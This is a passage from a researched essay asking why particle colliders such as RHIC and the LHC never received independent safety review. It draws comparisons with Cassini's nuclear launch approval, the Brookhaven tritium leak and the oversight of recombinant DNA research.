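Another risky scientific project of the 1990s, the Cassini spacecraft, did need the president's approval. Cassini was going to Saturn, where sunlight is too weak for solar panels, so it made electricity from the heat of 33 kilograms of decaying plutonium-238. This isotope can't explode like a bomb and is fairly harmless outside the body, but inhaled particles can cause cancer. Ambrose (2019), in *White House Overhauls Launch Approval Process for Nuclear Spacecraft*, explains that the 1977 directive then in effect required the president to approve every launch of a spacecraft with a nuclear system. A committee from several agencies reviewed the mission's safety before the White House science office decided which proposals reached him.

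Critics objected less to the launch than to a manoeuvre planned for August 1999, when Cassini would swing past the Earth to gain speed, coming within 500 miles of the surface at 42,300 miles an hour. NASA admitted that the casing around the plutonium would not survive an accidental plunge into the atmosphere, but put the chance of such an accident below one in a million. It estimated the additional deaths from cancer in percentages, which Johnson translates to about 5,000 deaths. Michio Kaku, a physicist in New York, thought 200,000 was more realistic. John Gofman, a retired biologist at Berkeley, said up to a million, and the radiation physicist Ernest Sternglass suggested 40 million.

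NASA's figures put the expected deaths from the fly-by at less than 0.005. Combining NASA's probability with Gofman's death toll gives no more than one. The CERN trio's upper bound for RHIC allowed for as many as 120 expected deaths. The comparison isn't quite fair, because NASA was estimating a risk while the trio was only setting a ceiling on one. Still, the American government had a procedure that sent the decision on Cassini to the president, and it's unclear whether RHIC went through anything similar.

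Cassini needed presidential approval because it carried 33 kilograms of plutonium, even though NASA had calculated that an accident was very unlikely. A collider has no comparable material to trigger a review. An official could have called RHIC an ordinary physics experiment and left it off the list, but that decision would have relied on the judgement that needed checking.

Launch reviews also involved the NRC, which Congress had kept out of the laboratories. In December 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the NRC take part in every relevant safety evaluation of a nuclear launch. According to a 1978 NRC document, the White House science office agreed within a month. The NRC could therefore help to check DOE plutonium intended for launch, although it had almost no say over how the DOE used such material on the ground.

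Cassini's review was still not fully independent. The DOE worked with NASA on the spacecraft's plutonium generators, and Johnson classes the whole arrangement as self-regulation. Opponents who sued in Hawaii to stop the launch lost because NASA had done the environmental study the law required. The judge held that the court was "not entitled to second guess the expertise of the federal agency". Cassini launched in October 1997 and passed the Earth safely.

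A few weeks after the fly-by, NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, which burned up in the Martian atmosphere because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones. In calculating the risk of Cassini hitting the Earth, NASA had put the chance of a software error sending the craft off course at 3 in a trillion, and of an error in the navigational design at 7 in 10 billion. One lost spacecraft doesn't prove that Cassini's figures were wrong, since Cassini had different software. But nobody could have learned from experience that such errors happen only a few times in a trillion. The reviews evidently hadn't stopped NASA from publishing the 3-in-a-trillion figure, so an outside check can be weak even when a government requires it.

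The reviews were also slow and expensive. A White House official told Ambrose that in recent decades they had generally taken four to seven years and cost at least $40 million each. With no guidance on how much risk was acceptable, the official said, agencies would "analyze and analyze until you run out of time". The 2019 memorandum said, among other limits, that the chance of an accident exposing any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation, five times the NRC's yearly limit for radiation workers, should be no higher than 1 in 100,000.

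The same reform sent fewer missions to the White House. The head of the sponsoring agency can now approve many launches. Whether a government mission needs higher approval depends largely on how much radioactive material it carries, what fuel it uses and how likely a serious accident is, according to its safety analysis. A standing board from several agencies reviews the larger missions, but it looks for gaps in the sponsor's analysis rather than repeating it. This is cheaper and probably sensible for a familiar technology, but it again relies partly on the sponsor's own estimate, which would be a much bigger drawback for a danger nobody had faced before.

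### RHIC after the review

Brookhaven's panel assessed a machine that would collide gold nuclei for ten years at a planned rate. RHIC ran far longer, with its closure reported for early 2026, and the laboratory also used it to collide copper and uranium nuclei. By its 2014 run, RHIC was operating at 18 times the collision rate of the original design, according to *What are the chances that a particle collider's strangelets will destroy the Earth?* (Phys.org 2014).

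A higher rate weakens the old reassurances. If the machine ran for as many hours at 18 times the rate, the CERN trio's bound would rise from 1 in 500 million a year to about 1 in 28 million. With a world population of 7 billion, that means at most about 250 expected deaths a year.

RHIC had also begun to run at lower energies, which the original panel had expected to be more dangerous. A strangelet is more likely to survive in a cooler collision. RHIC's beams were designed to give each proton or neutron an energy of 100 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), but the 2014 run included three weeks at 7.3 GeV. Older accelerators had already collided nuclei at comparable energies, though, so these collisions were less novel than the first gold collisions in 2000.

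Johnson and Michael Baram, a retired law professor from Boston University, called for a new assessment in 2014. Two physicists at Brookhaven told Johnson that there had been "no issue" with the collisions so far, and that the programme was therefore safe. But a dozen years without visible harm was weak evidence against the strangelet scenario, because the CERN trio had accepted that a strangelet might sit inside the Earth for years or even centuries before it did noticeable damage.

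They wanted the work done by a nine-member commission that Congress had just set up to examine whether the national laboratories were worth their cost. Its members would come from science, engineering, management and finance, and Brookhaven had not chosen them. In 2013 a separate government advisory panel had recommended closing RHIC within a few years to save money. The government had thus twice arranged for people outside Brookhaven to consider whether the collider was a good use of public funds, but when Johnson published his study in 2016, nobody had produced a new assessment of whether it was safe.

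## Why did no one with political weight demand a review?

Congress could have made RHIC's funding conditional on an outside review, and a majority of CERN's member states could have ordered one for the LHC. Neither step required a court or a new treaty. But politicians rarely demand such reviews unless someone presses them to, and hardly anyone did.

### What the risk was worth to one person

Most people had very little reason to press for a review. Richard Posner, the judge who had proposed a federal review board, puts the median estimate of the value of an American worker's life at $7 million in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). Economists work this out from what people pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $70 to escape a 1 in 100,000 chance of death values his life at $7 million. For RHIC, Posner guessed a 1 in 10 million chance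 of disaster each year, or about 1 in a million over the planned ten years. At that rate, removing the ten-year risk would be worth $7 to each person. At the CERN trio's upper bound of 1 in 50 million, it would be worth 14 cents.

By Posner's guess, removing the risk was worth $7 to each American. For 280 million people, that comes to almost $2 billion, more than three times the $600 million that RHIC cost to build. But $7 is hardly worth an hour of anyone's time, and few people join a campaign for so little.

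The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a large shared interest often produces no political pressure. Everybody would benefit from safer experiments whether or not they had campaigned for them, so each person has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake can organise much more easily.

The physicists were a group of that kind. *The Black Hole Case* reports that CERN had about 2,500 employees and that nearly 9,000 physicists around the world were officially involved in its experiments. Many of them had planned years of their careers around the LHC. Posner thought that RHIC mainly satisfied the curiosity of physicists. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of Posner's book, described the view more bluntly, as being that such research serves national pride and "the intellectual passion of a tiny elite group". Even if that undersells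 the science, Olson would expect a small group with an intense interest to win.

RHIC's supporters could also find money quickly, whereas an outside safety review had no backer with similar means. The 2006 budget and higher electricity prices would have cut the collider's running time that year from 20 weeks to 12. *Hedge Fund Finances RHIC*, a post on a mathematics blog, reported that a group led by Jim Simons, a former mathematician who ran the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, had contributed money to keep it running.

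The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Compulsory review of colliders would have put the costs on a few laboratories and spread the benefits over everyone. Wilson thought that policies of this kind need an "entrepreneur" who can stir up the public, often with the help of a scandal or a disaster. The usual example is Ralph Nader, who could point to crashes when he campaigned for safer cars in the 1960s.

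Dispersed groups do sometimes get their way. Jonathan Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, pointed out that Olson's theory seems to rule out the Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Both protect huge numbers of people at the expense of a few industries, so the small size of each person's stake can't be the whole explanation. But city dwellers could see smog and scientists had measured the loss of ozone, while nobody had seen any damage from a collider.

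### A danger nobody has lived through

Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, called this problem the "tragedy of the uncommons". In a tragedy of the commons, people use up something they share, such as a fishery, and the growing shortage is a warning to stop. A rare catastrophe may come with no warning. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), Wiener argued that the strongest reason to take precautions against such risks is that societies can't learn from experience how to manage them.

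He identified three causes of neglect. First, people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, and an unprecedented disaster offers none. Second, their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so six billion deaths don't feel a thousand times worse than six million. Third, the threat of punishment stops working. A chemical company takes care partly because it fears lawsuits, but if a collider destroyed the Earth, no one would be left to sue.

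In other industries, insurers have a reason to demand reviews, because they lose money when their clients are careless. Lipsitch and colleagues (2016) suggest compulsory liability insurance as one remedy for the way institutions underrate unpredictable risks, but it would not have helped here. Another chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book explains that insurance works best when there is evidence to price a risk and enough capital to cover the loss, and for a global catastrophe there is neither. CERN therefore had no insurer with a financial reason to ask whether strangelets were possible.

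Posner's explanations of neglect are more about politicians than voters. One is that politicians serve short terms. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has slightly less than a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next decade, so a politician who ignores it will probably have left office before it happens. On his guess for RHIC, the chance of disaster during a senator's six-year term was about 1 in 1.7 million. A senator's incentive to act was even weaker than that figure suggests, because no voters would survive to blame him.

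Posner also thought that officials have so much to deal with that they ignore risks below some threshold. And when a danger crosses borders, governments may wait for somebody else to pay. He had poorer countries in mind, but CERN's twenty member states had the same temptation, since a review that one of them paid for would have protected them all.

In *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of his 2004 book, Posner complained that possible extinction got less attention than gay marriage or the federal deficit. But the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed made terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easy to imagine. By his figures, federal spending on defence against it then rose from $571 million in 2002, including a supplement, to more than $2 billion in 2003. Asteroids have left craters, and one exploded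 over Siberia in 1908. NASA was spending $4 million a year on mapping the dangerous ones, which Posner thought far too little. For colliders, Parson put the cost of the risk assessments, plus any small delay they caused, at perhaps $100,000 to a few million dollars.

This account understates how easily the public is frightened. Both Wiener and Parson cite research showing that people often exaggerate rare risks if they find them dreadful or uncontrollable. A machine that might destroy the planet fits that description, and one did alarm people in the summer of 1999.

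Colliders are also an exception to Wiener's generalisation that rare catastrophic risks usually worry experts more than the public. Astronomers, for instance, worry about asteroids, and they have journals, professional societies and access to officials. The people who raised the alarm about colliders were readers of *Scientific American*, whereas Kapusta, the nuclear physicist who wrote a history of these scares, knew of "no professional physicist who is truly worried". The scientists who might have lobbied for a review mostly thought it unnecessary, and many of them were waiting for the machine.

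### Who did press?

The most persistent campaigners were Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho in the United States, and Schröter and Otto Rössler in Europe, along with small groups such as LHC-Kritik in Austria. They had little money and few allies. Physicists could easily refute some of their claims, which made their request for an outside review easy to dismiss too, although the case for a review didn't depend on their physics being right.

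In 2005 Wiener thought that Posner and Jared Diamond, who had just published a book on why societies collapse, might make it respectable to discuss disaster. He observed that people usually dismiss doomsayers as fanatics, but that this was hard to do with a conservative judge known for attacking wasteful regulation. According to the bookseller Powell's, the philosopher Peter Singer did advise readers of the *New York Times Book Review* to take the message of Posner's book seriously. But as a sitting judge, Posner could hardly lobby Congress for a law he proposed in a book.

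Kent and Calogero published papers, but neither led an organisation. Johnson, the law professor, has kept pressing the question. In a book proposal, also called *The Black Hole Case*, he writes that if an experiment destroys the Earth, "it will be because of a failure of law". He and the others produced a body of writing on the subject, but they had no members or votes to offer a politician.

Rees came closest to having political weight. By 2008 he was president of the Royal Society and had a seat in the House of Lords, and Britain was one of CERN's member states. If he had publicly demanded an outside review of the LHC, ministers would have had to answer him. Instead, in a comment quoted on CERN's web page about the collider's safety, he said that one or two places had misquoted his book, and he referred people to the latest safety study.

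### How a report ended the story

In 1999 press coverage had almost the effect that pressure from a constituency would have had. *Scientific American* later wrote that its exchange of letters had "sparked a wave of newspaper stories". Within weeks, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, responded by asking for a review.

The same response ended their interest. The panel finished its report by the end of September, and Eric Johnson and Michael Baram said in the *International Business Times* (2014) that a new round of stories then "wrote the controversy's epitaph". Kent's criticism came the following year, Calogero's after that, and the books by Rees and Posner in 2003 and 2004, when the collider was already running and the story was old.

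Journalists had good reason to stop covering the story once the alarm had received an official answer, because a physicist's objection to the exponent in a risk bound would make a poor follow-up. Their summaries were also simpler than the report. *Physics Today* assured readers that even the physicists who had raised the scenarios recognised them as extremely remote. *Scientific American* said that a strangelet would exist too briefly to do harm, which was only one of several links in the panel's argument. In May 2000 an article published by the Center for Inquiry (2000), an American organisation that promotes scientific scepticism, used the survival of the Moon "to put all doomsday notions to rest". The CERN trio had already pointed out the flaw in that argument in print, and the Brookhaven panel revised its own report the same month.

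The cycle also discouraged scientists from admitting doubt. The *Sunday Times* quoted John Nelson, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, as saying that any risk was "astonishingly unlikely" but that he couldn't prove there was none. Kapusta thought this would hardly comfort a layman. When he said so in a 2005 talk, Nelson shouted from the audience that the newspaper had misquoted him. Kapusta concluded that physicists needed to communicate better, and he correctly predicted that the same thing would happen at the LHC. CERN had its safety reports ready before the machine started.

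### The 2014 appeal

Johnson and Baram tried to restart the discussion in 2014, when they asked the new commission on the DOE's laboratories to consider RHIC's risks as well as its cost, which was about $160 million a year. They knew the commission was an imperfect choice. The energy secretary would appoint its members, who could not work for the DOE or its contractors but could be physicists with a career interest in RHIC. The commission also had until February 2015 to report, while the low-energy run that worried the two lawyers was about to start. They turned to it because they had given up on Congress, which they thought usually waits for a disaster before it considers risk, and on the courts, which they thought avoid cases about large experiments.

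The appeal got some coverage but apparently no public reply. The commission's final report, in October 2015, dealt mainly with management and recommended that the DOE give its laboratories more freedom.

It would have been odd for the commission to take up the subject, since Congress had created it in response to complaints about money. Such complaints can end an accelerator project. As Kapusta notes, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas in 1993, after spending $2 billion of a projected $10 billion. Scientists in other fields want the same funds, and some members of Congress build careers on cutting budgets. No similar groups pushed for attention to risk. Johnson's argument was also hard to turn into a slogan. He told Phys.org that he couldn't say whether RHIC was dangerous enough to shut down, only that its safety assessment was out of date and had never been independent.

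### The leak next door

Brookhaven's neighbours had recently shown how much an organised group could achieve. In January 1997 the laboratory disclosed that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, had leaked into the groundwater under its site. It came from a pool of used fuel from the High Flux Beam Reactor, a research reactor unconnected with RHIC. The tritium had not reached anyone's drinking water, and officials thought the health risk negligible. But Long Islanders drink groundwater, and the pool had probably leaked for years while the laboratory put off drilling the wells that would have revealed the leak.

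Residents organised, and celebrities with homes nearby and local members of Congress supported them. In May 1997 the energy secretary, Federico Peña, dismissed Associated Universities, the contractor that had run Brookhaven since 1947. The reactor was already shut for refuelling when the leak was discovered, and it never ran again. Peña's successor, Bill Richardson, closed it permanently in November 1999, about a month after the strangelet panel reported.

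In the same season, at the same laboratory, a tritium leak that had harmed nobody led to the closure of a reactor, while the question of whether strangelets could destroy the Earth led to one report and no delay. The leak was the smaller danger, but the reactor's neighbours had wells and house prices to protect, a particular company to blame, and tritium measurements they could read. They had no more to lose from strangelets than people in Tokyo did.

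The leak may help explain why Brookhaven responded so quickly in 1999. Marburger had become director the year before, under the contractor that replaced Associated Universities, so he knew how public distrust had hurt his predecessors. A quick report from respected physicists was a sensible way to prevent more distrust.

Local pressure makes officials act, and nobody applied it to RHIC. An organised public might still have handled strangelets badly. Physicists lost a valuable source of neutrons over a leak that posed almost no danger, so local pressure can depend much more on how visible a risk is than on how large it is.

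### Did the public simply agree?

A more flattering explanation for the silence is that people heard the physicists' answer and believed it. Almost every expert said the collider was safe. A column in *The Harvard Crimson* about Posner's book reported that Harvard physicists rejected his calculation, and suggested that most people might tolerate the risk. A citizen could reasonably trust those physicists over one judge.

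People also have to ignore most predictions of doom, because no one has time to demand a review of each. Wiener noted in 2005 that the lower the probability one is willing to consider, the more catastrophes one can imagine, until there are too many to investigate.

This explains why most people didn't campaign after October 1999, and it probably accounts for more of the silence than Posner would like. It explains less about the weeks before the report, when people were alarmed and had no answer yet. Kapusta's history mentions no politician who asked for outside reviewers during that time. The explanation also doesn't cover the period after May 2000, when the panel had withdrawn the phrase "comfortable margin". The public had accepted the earlier version, and hardly anyone had an incentive to say that it had changed.

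Physicists' expertise on quarks also doesn't determine how much risk is worth taking for knowledge. Parson thought Posner's figures too weak to settle the matter and expected any decision to restrict such research to depend on a conflict between prudence and the bold pursuit of knowledge. That choice is political, and ordinary citizens had no practical way to raise it by themselves. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of Posner's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says he blamed institutions for failing to make up for the limitations of individual citizens. Given the figure of $7 a head, he was right to look to them, because an official whose job included asking about such risks would not have needed public support to do so.

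## Did laboratories fear the precedent a review would set?

John Marburger at Brookhaven and the heads of CERN could have invited outsiders to review their experiments without waiting for voters or politicians to demand it. They ordered some reviews, but not independent ones, perhaps because they worried that an independent review could make an absurd claim look serious, lead outsiders to expect a say over the next machine, or show alarmists that a frightening enough story will hold up any experiment.

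### Making an absurd claim look serious

In 1999 Robert Jaffe, who chaired the Brookhaven panel, explained the dilemma that Marburger, the laboratory's director, had faced. Ignoring the question would make him look careless, but appointing a panel would make the question look legitimate.

Marburger tried to avoid both outcomes. On 19 July 1999, the day after the *Sunday Times* story, he issued a statement saying that responsible scientists had studied the matter and found "no chance" of a disaster. He then announced that he had asked experts for a comprehensive report on the safety of each scenario. Held (1999) copied the statement to a physics mailing list in *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?*.

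Within three days, Michael Parks, a member of the public, wrote to a Brookhaven physicist asking why the experts needed to report on something that had no chance of happening. He thought the announcement contradicted the earlier reassurance. Parks, who had two young sons, added that physicists should get used to "hearing from the people you might just end up killing".

The *Sunday Times* had said the committee would investigate whether the project could go disastrously wrong. But in a story that Held also copied, Marburger told the Long Island newspaper *Newsday* that he wanted a "white paper" on the science of the collider and on why the wilder speculation wasn't credible. This gave the fears less credit, but he had also settled the answer before the panel reported. In the same story, Jaffe called the idea of a catastrophe "preposterous" and said it was less likely than aliens landing in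 Texas to announce that the New York Yankees were aliens too.

On 16 August, while the panel was still reviewing the machine's safety, some 500 employees celebrated the official start of RHIC's operations, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999). High-energy collisions were still months away, but it was odd to celebrate before the review was finished.

Jaffe had reason to be blunt with *Newsday*, because his earlier candour had gone badly. He had told the *Sunday Times* that the risk was exceedingly small but that the probability of something unusual happening was "not zero". The remark appeared under the headline about destroying the Earth, and the *Village Voice*, a New York weekly, repeated it. Frank Wilczek had to help write the report that dismissed strangelets after bringing them up himself. Discover's *World Science Festival* relates that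 he found his reply to *Scientific American*'s readers boring because it relied on cosmic rays, and added strangelets to spice it up.

In 1993 two other physicists, Subal Das Gupta and Gary Westfall, wrote a few sentences in *Physics Today* about the Bevalac, the Berkeley machine whose safety a committee had considered in 1978. They said that people had met behind closed doors to decide whether to abort the experiments, and that "fortunately no such disaster has yet occurred". The following year the FBI put both men on a watch list, fearing that the article might attract the Unabomber, who was posting bombs to scientists. Kapusta, who had drafted the passage for them, later found that the bomber's papers didn't mention either man.

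Physicists therefore had good reason to think that discussing a remote danger publicly could make it seem less remote. Jaffe's remark is also direct testimony from someone who knew the director's problem at first hand. But the dilemma exists only when a review is unusual. Nobody concludes that a tunnel is dangerous because its builders filed an environmental assessment, since every tunnel needs one. A precedent of safety reviews for every new collider would have solved the problem Jaffe described, because Marburger could have allowed a review without endorsing anyone's fears.

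### Giving outsiders a say over the next machine

A director might also fear for the budget. Johnson argues that admitting a need for delay could have ended a project politically.

Accelerator builders knew how easily governments could cancel their projects. RHIC occupied a tunnel that Brookhaven had dug for an earlier collider, ISABELLE, which the government cancelled in 1983 for scientific, technical and financial reasons. Ten years later, Congress cancelled a much larger collider in Texas and ordered its unfinished tunnel filled in so that nobody could revive the project. Neither cancellation was due to fears about the end of the world, but a director who had seen both would not have wanted to give Congress another reason to hesitate.

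The tritium leak had also just shown Brookhaven how much a safety scare could harm a laboratory. *Crisis Science*, an online essay about the leak, puts the cost of one part of the response at $11.2 million. To pay for it, the laboratory ended some of its research, including its oceanography programme. Tara O'Toole, then an assistant secretary at the DOE, later recalled "real pressure to close the lab". In June 1997 Physics Today reported that some laboratory directors took the energy secretary's remarks about Brookhaven as a "mayday" alert to every laboratory the department owned.

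Brookhaven's spokeswoman, Mona Rowe, also linked public confidence to money. She told the Village Voice that people who were educated and confident enough about science would fund this kind of research, and called that "an act of trust and faith". Jaffe had his own interest in the programme. He recalls in Zierler (2020), *Interview of Robert Jaffe*, that Brookhaven enlisted him to advocate using RHIC to study the spin of protons, and that he served on several of its senior advisory committees.

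All this makes Johnson's explanation plausible, but it is still an inference. In 1997 the directors were alarmed about how the department managed its laboratories, and Rowe was talking about public support for research in general. Neither statement shows that Marburger considered outside reviewers and rejected them to protect RHIC.

He could also have drawn the opposite lesson from the leak. Scott Cullen, a lawyer for a local group critical of the laboratory, told *Newsday* that residents were no longer willing to dismiss anything they read about it. An assessment by people the laboratory hadn't chosen would have been worth more to those neighbours than one by its own advisers. A review that began during construction need not have delayed anything.

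### Can a review written to reassure also be honest?

In June 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence, compared the RHIC review with the secret Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere, which ended by calling for further work. *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, a short summary posted for later readers, describes the Los Alamos report as a genuine discussion of the risks and the RHIC review as public relations.

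Yudkowsky blamed the public, arguing that scientists who openly admit even a slight, uncertain danger put their funding at risk. In his view, they have already lost once the public is debating how much risk to accept in exchange for progress. He therefore thought an honest assessment would have to be classified, written by experts for experts and kept from the public for fifty years.

One reader suggested a simpler reason for the difference. Edward Teller and his co-authors could freely mention remaining doubts because the government was going to pay for the bomb anyway, whereas the RHIC panel had no such assurance. If so, secure funding can produce candour without secrecy.

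The Bevalac is a useful test of whether privacy makes a review more thorough, because its committee met in private and barely circulated its findings. In the position paper that Kapusta reprints, the members mentioned a "remote possibility" of disaster but didn't ask for more research. They had the privacy Yudkowsky wanted, but they were no more thorough than the Brookhaven panel.

Secrecy would also have kept out the people who improved the RHIC report, such as Kent, who could correct its treatment of risk only because he could read it. Nobody cut RHIC's funding after the panel toned down its reassurances, but the press hardly noticed the revision, so this was a weak test of Yudkowsky's prediction.

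Yudkowsky's diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy. Marburger asked the panel for the arguments that addressed the safety of RHIC, and that request invited a defence of the experiment. A panel asked to find the most plausible way for the experiment to go wrong would have written a different report, even for the same readers. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) then presented the result to the public as a finding of "no danger".

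CERN's behaviour counts against the idea that laboratories feared reviews as such. It commissioned and published one in 2003, and did so again in 2008 after seeing what happened at Brookhaven. The 2008 reviewers even considered what would happen if black holes failed to evaporate, although they didn't believe this. A laboratory afraid of making strange ideas look serious would hardly have examined them so closely. But CERN's management decided who served on both groups and when they started, so these reviews don't show whether it would have accepted an independent one.

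### Would strict standards stop all research?

When Kent proposed much stricter limits on catastrophic risk, people told him the limits were "impossibly Utopian". They argued that if society applied the limits consistently, it would have to give up colliders and many other activities, and progress would stop.

Kent called this defeatism. Regulators already keep some risks below one in a million, and he saw no obvious reason why careful work couldn't push the risk from a specific catastrophe many orders of magnitude lower. He accepted that strict rules might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, and that society would have to reconsider the rules if nobody could apply them consistently. But he thought it premature to worry until someone identified actual experiments that the rules would wrongly forbid.

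This reply works better for reviews than for Kent's numerical limit. Suppose a collider's chance of destroying the Earth must be below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument contains a serious flaw. The annual risk if the argument is flawed must then be below 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. Reviewers could rarely demonstrate that for a new kind of experiment, so a strict regulator might never approve one. Requiring an outside opinion does not have this effect, because whoever receives the opinion can still judge the remaining doubt acceptable.

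Kent heard this objection in private discussions with people he doesn't name, who had thought about collider risk. But he doesn't report that any laboratory refused an outside review because of it.

### Sorting serious claims from idle ones

Some physicists thought they had already heard too many false alarms. *Disaster caused by Heavy Ion Collisions at RHIC?*, a paper from March 2000, complains of "some crackpots" who predict danger whenever a machine reaches a new range of energy. In July 1999, a reporter from an online news service asked Brookhaven whether its collider had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane, which had crashed off Massachusetts that month after flying past Long Island.

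A rule that halted an experiment after any allegation would give alarmists a veto. One that required a professional standard of proof, as Germany's constitutional court nearly did, would rule out challenges from almost everyone except the physicists who wanted the experiment. A workable rule would need physicists with no stake in the experiment to make a quick preliminary check while the work continued.

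The screeners would first need to define which harms count. Johnson limits his proposal for court review to catastrophic and irreversible dangers, for which nobody could compensate the victims. That would leave radiation leaks and ordinary accidents to other regulators. A claim would also have to explain how the experiment could cause the harm. The screeners would ask whether established physics contradicts any step of the explanation, and should help amateurs state their ideas properly. They shouldn't ask whether the harm is likely, because physicists already dismiss unlikely ideas too quickly for this purpose. Finally, they would check whether the same process has occurred in nature often enough to settle the question.

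The table applies these questions to claims that people made about RHIC and the LHC.

| Claim | Does known physics rule out a step? | Has nature already tested it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC makes a black hole under ordinary gravity | Yes, the energy is far too spread out | Not needed | Dismiss |
| A positive strangelet at RHIC fuses with nearby atoms | Yes, electrical repulsion prevents it | Not needed | Dismiss |
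| RHIC causes vacuum decay | No | Yes, by an enormous margin | Dismiss |
| RHIC makes a negative strangelet | No, though every step is unlikely | Disputed, because natural products usually move faster | Full review |
| The LHC makes a black hole that doesn't evaporate | No, if extra dimensions exist | Disputed in 2003, for the same reason | Full review |

A physicist could answer the first three questions in a few days. Brookhaven and CERN spent most of their effort on the other two, so reviewers using the screen would have focused on roughly the right questions.

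Screening would also need a deadline, written reasons, and a rule that nobody can reopen a dismissed claim without a new argument. Otherwise a persistent litigant such as Walter Wagner could keep the screeners busy for years. Full reviews would be rare, since only a handful of machines took heavy-ion experiments to much higher energies between the Bevalac in the 1970s and the LHC. Johnson expects federal agencies to do more large-scale research, which would add to the workload, but he also points out that small risks accumulate as the experiments multiply.

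A screening panel can still fail, because its members might share the assumptions of the people they are checking, and they would never hear about a danger that nobody has imagined. But the existence of cranks is a reason to design the process for submitting concerns carefully, and it doesn't explain why there was no such process.

### What the archives could settle

Directors seldom write down that they fear a precedent, but their letters can show when they ordered a review. It is still unclear how Brookhaven's review began. Marburger told *Newsday* that he had decided on the report several weeks before the *Sunday Times* story, but the newspaper said he had set up the committee the previous week. Brookhaven later said that he convened it in July. His letters to the four members would show whether he acted before the story appeared, perhaps because of Wagner's lawsuit in May, and exactly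 what he asked them to do.

The February 2000 memo to Marburger about comparing collider risk with asteroids could test Yudkowsky's claim about how an audience affects candour. If the staff discussed doubts there that they left out of their public statements, that would support his claim. Brookhaven's correspondence with the DOE might show whether anyone proposed outside reviewers and whether fear of delay decided the matter. At CERN, the useful papers would be the 2002 and 2007 documents on choosing the reviewers, and records of the Council's discussions before it consulted its Scientific Policy Committee in 2008.

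A letter in which a director turned down outsiders for fear of losing the next machine would confirm Johnson's suspicion. If the files contain no such letter, the directors may have kept their fears to themselves, or they may never have thought to ask anyone but physicists they knew.

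## Why did outside review take hold for other dangerous research?

Doctors and biologists also run experiments that can harm people who never agreed to them. Since the 1960s the American government has required somebody other than the experimenter to approve many of these in advance. The reviewers have often been less independent than Kent or Calogero would have liked, but researchers can't decline the review, whereas Brookhaven's director could have. If one of the five explanations is the reason colliders never got independent review, the obstacle it describes should be missing, or much weaker, in the fields where review took hold.

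### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and colonised people, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years other laboratories had an easy way to join DNA from different species, and biologists call the result recombinant DNA. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on its dangers.

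In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science* asking biologists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried it most, such as moving genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to create an advisory committee, and NIH did so that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. NIH turned their conclusions into guidelines in June 1976. These banned a few experiments, required stricter containment for riskier ones, and made each university run a biosafety committee.

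In 1974, nobody had been hurt by recombinant DNA research, and nobody could calculate its risk. Much the same was true of RHIC in 1999, so the lack of victims can't by itself explain why the collider escaped outside review. The danger that first prompted oversight of molecular biology was hypothetical, and molecular biologists had raised it themselves, although Calogero's colleagues thought the field needed watching because its dangers were real.

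Biologists could accept outside review more easily than physicists could. A biologist who postponed an experiment lost some months, whereas RHIC's builders had spent more than a decade on a machine built only for the experiments in question. Biologists also had reason to worry about their own students and technicians, who would have been the first people an altered bacterium infected.

NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for the research. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants, but companies without NIH money could choose whether to comply. In 1977 Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Scientists feared setting a precedent here too, but that fear helped the review survive because most biologists preferred NIH's guidelines to a law.

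The advisory committee was hardly independent, because it belonged to the agency that funded the work and its first members were scientists. In 1978 the government enlarged it and added people from fields such as law and ethics.

A more independent review took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected, and in 1976 the city council suspended that work while a panel of residents reviewed it. The panel included a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of its members worked on recombinant DNA or had a stake in the experiments. After months of hearings they recommended letting the research go ahead under conditions slightly stricter than NIH's, which the council made law in February 1977. Harvard hadn't chosen the panel and couldn't refuse it, and the council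 could have banned the work.

This casts doubt on the claim that only insiders can judge. The panel had an easier job than a strangelet panel would have had, because bacteria are easier to explain than quark matter and the panel mostly had to decide which precautions were enough. But it listened to experts on both sides and then decided how much risk was acceptable, a decision physicists had kept for themselves. Calogero feared that generalists would panic, but the panel didn't.

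The organisms people feared never appeared. As evidence came in, NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines, and a large industry grew up under them. Kent's critics had warned that strict standards would bring research to a halt, but that did not happen here. The advisory committee moved on to gene therapy, and in 2019 NIH renamed it, broadened its brief and ended its review of individual experiments.

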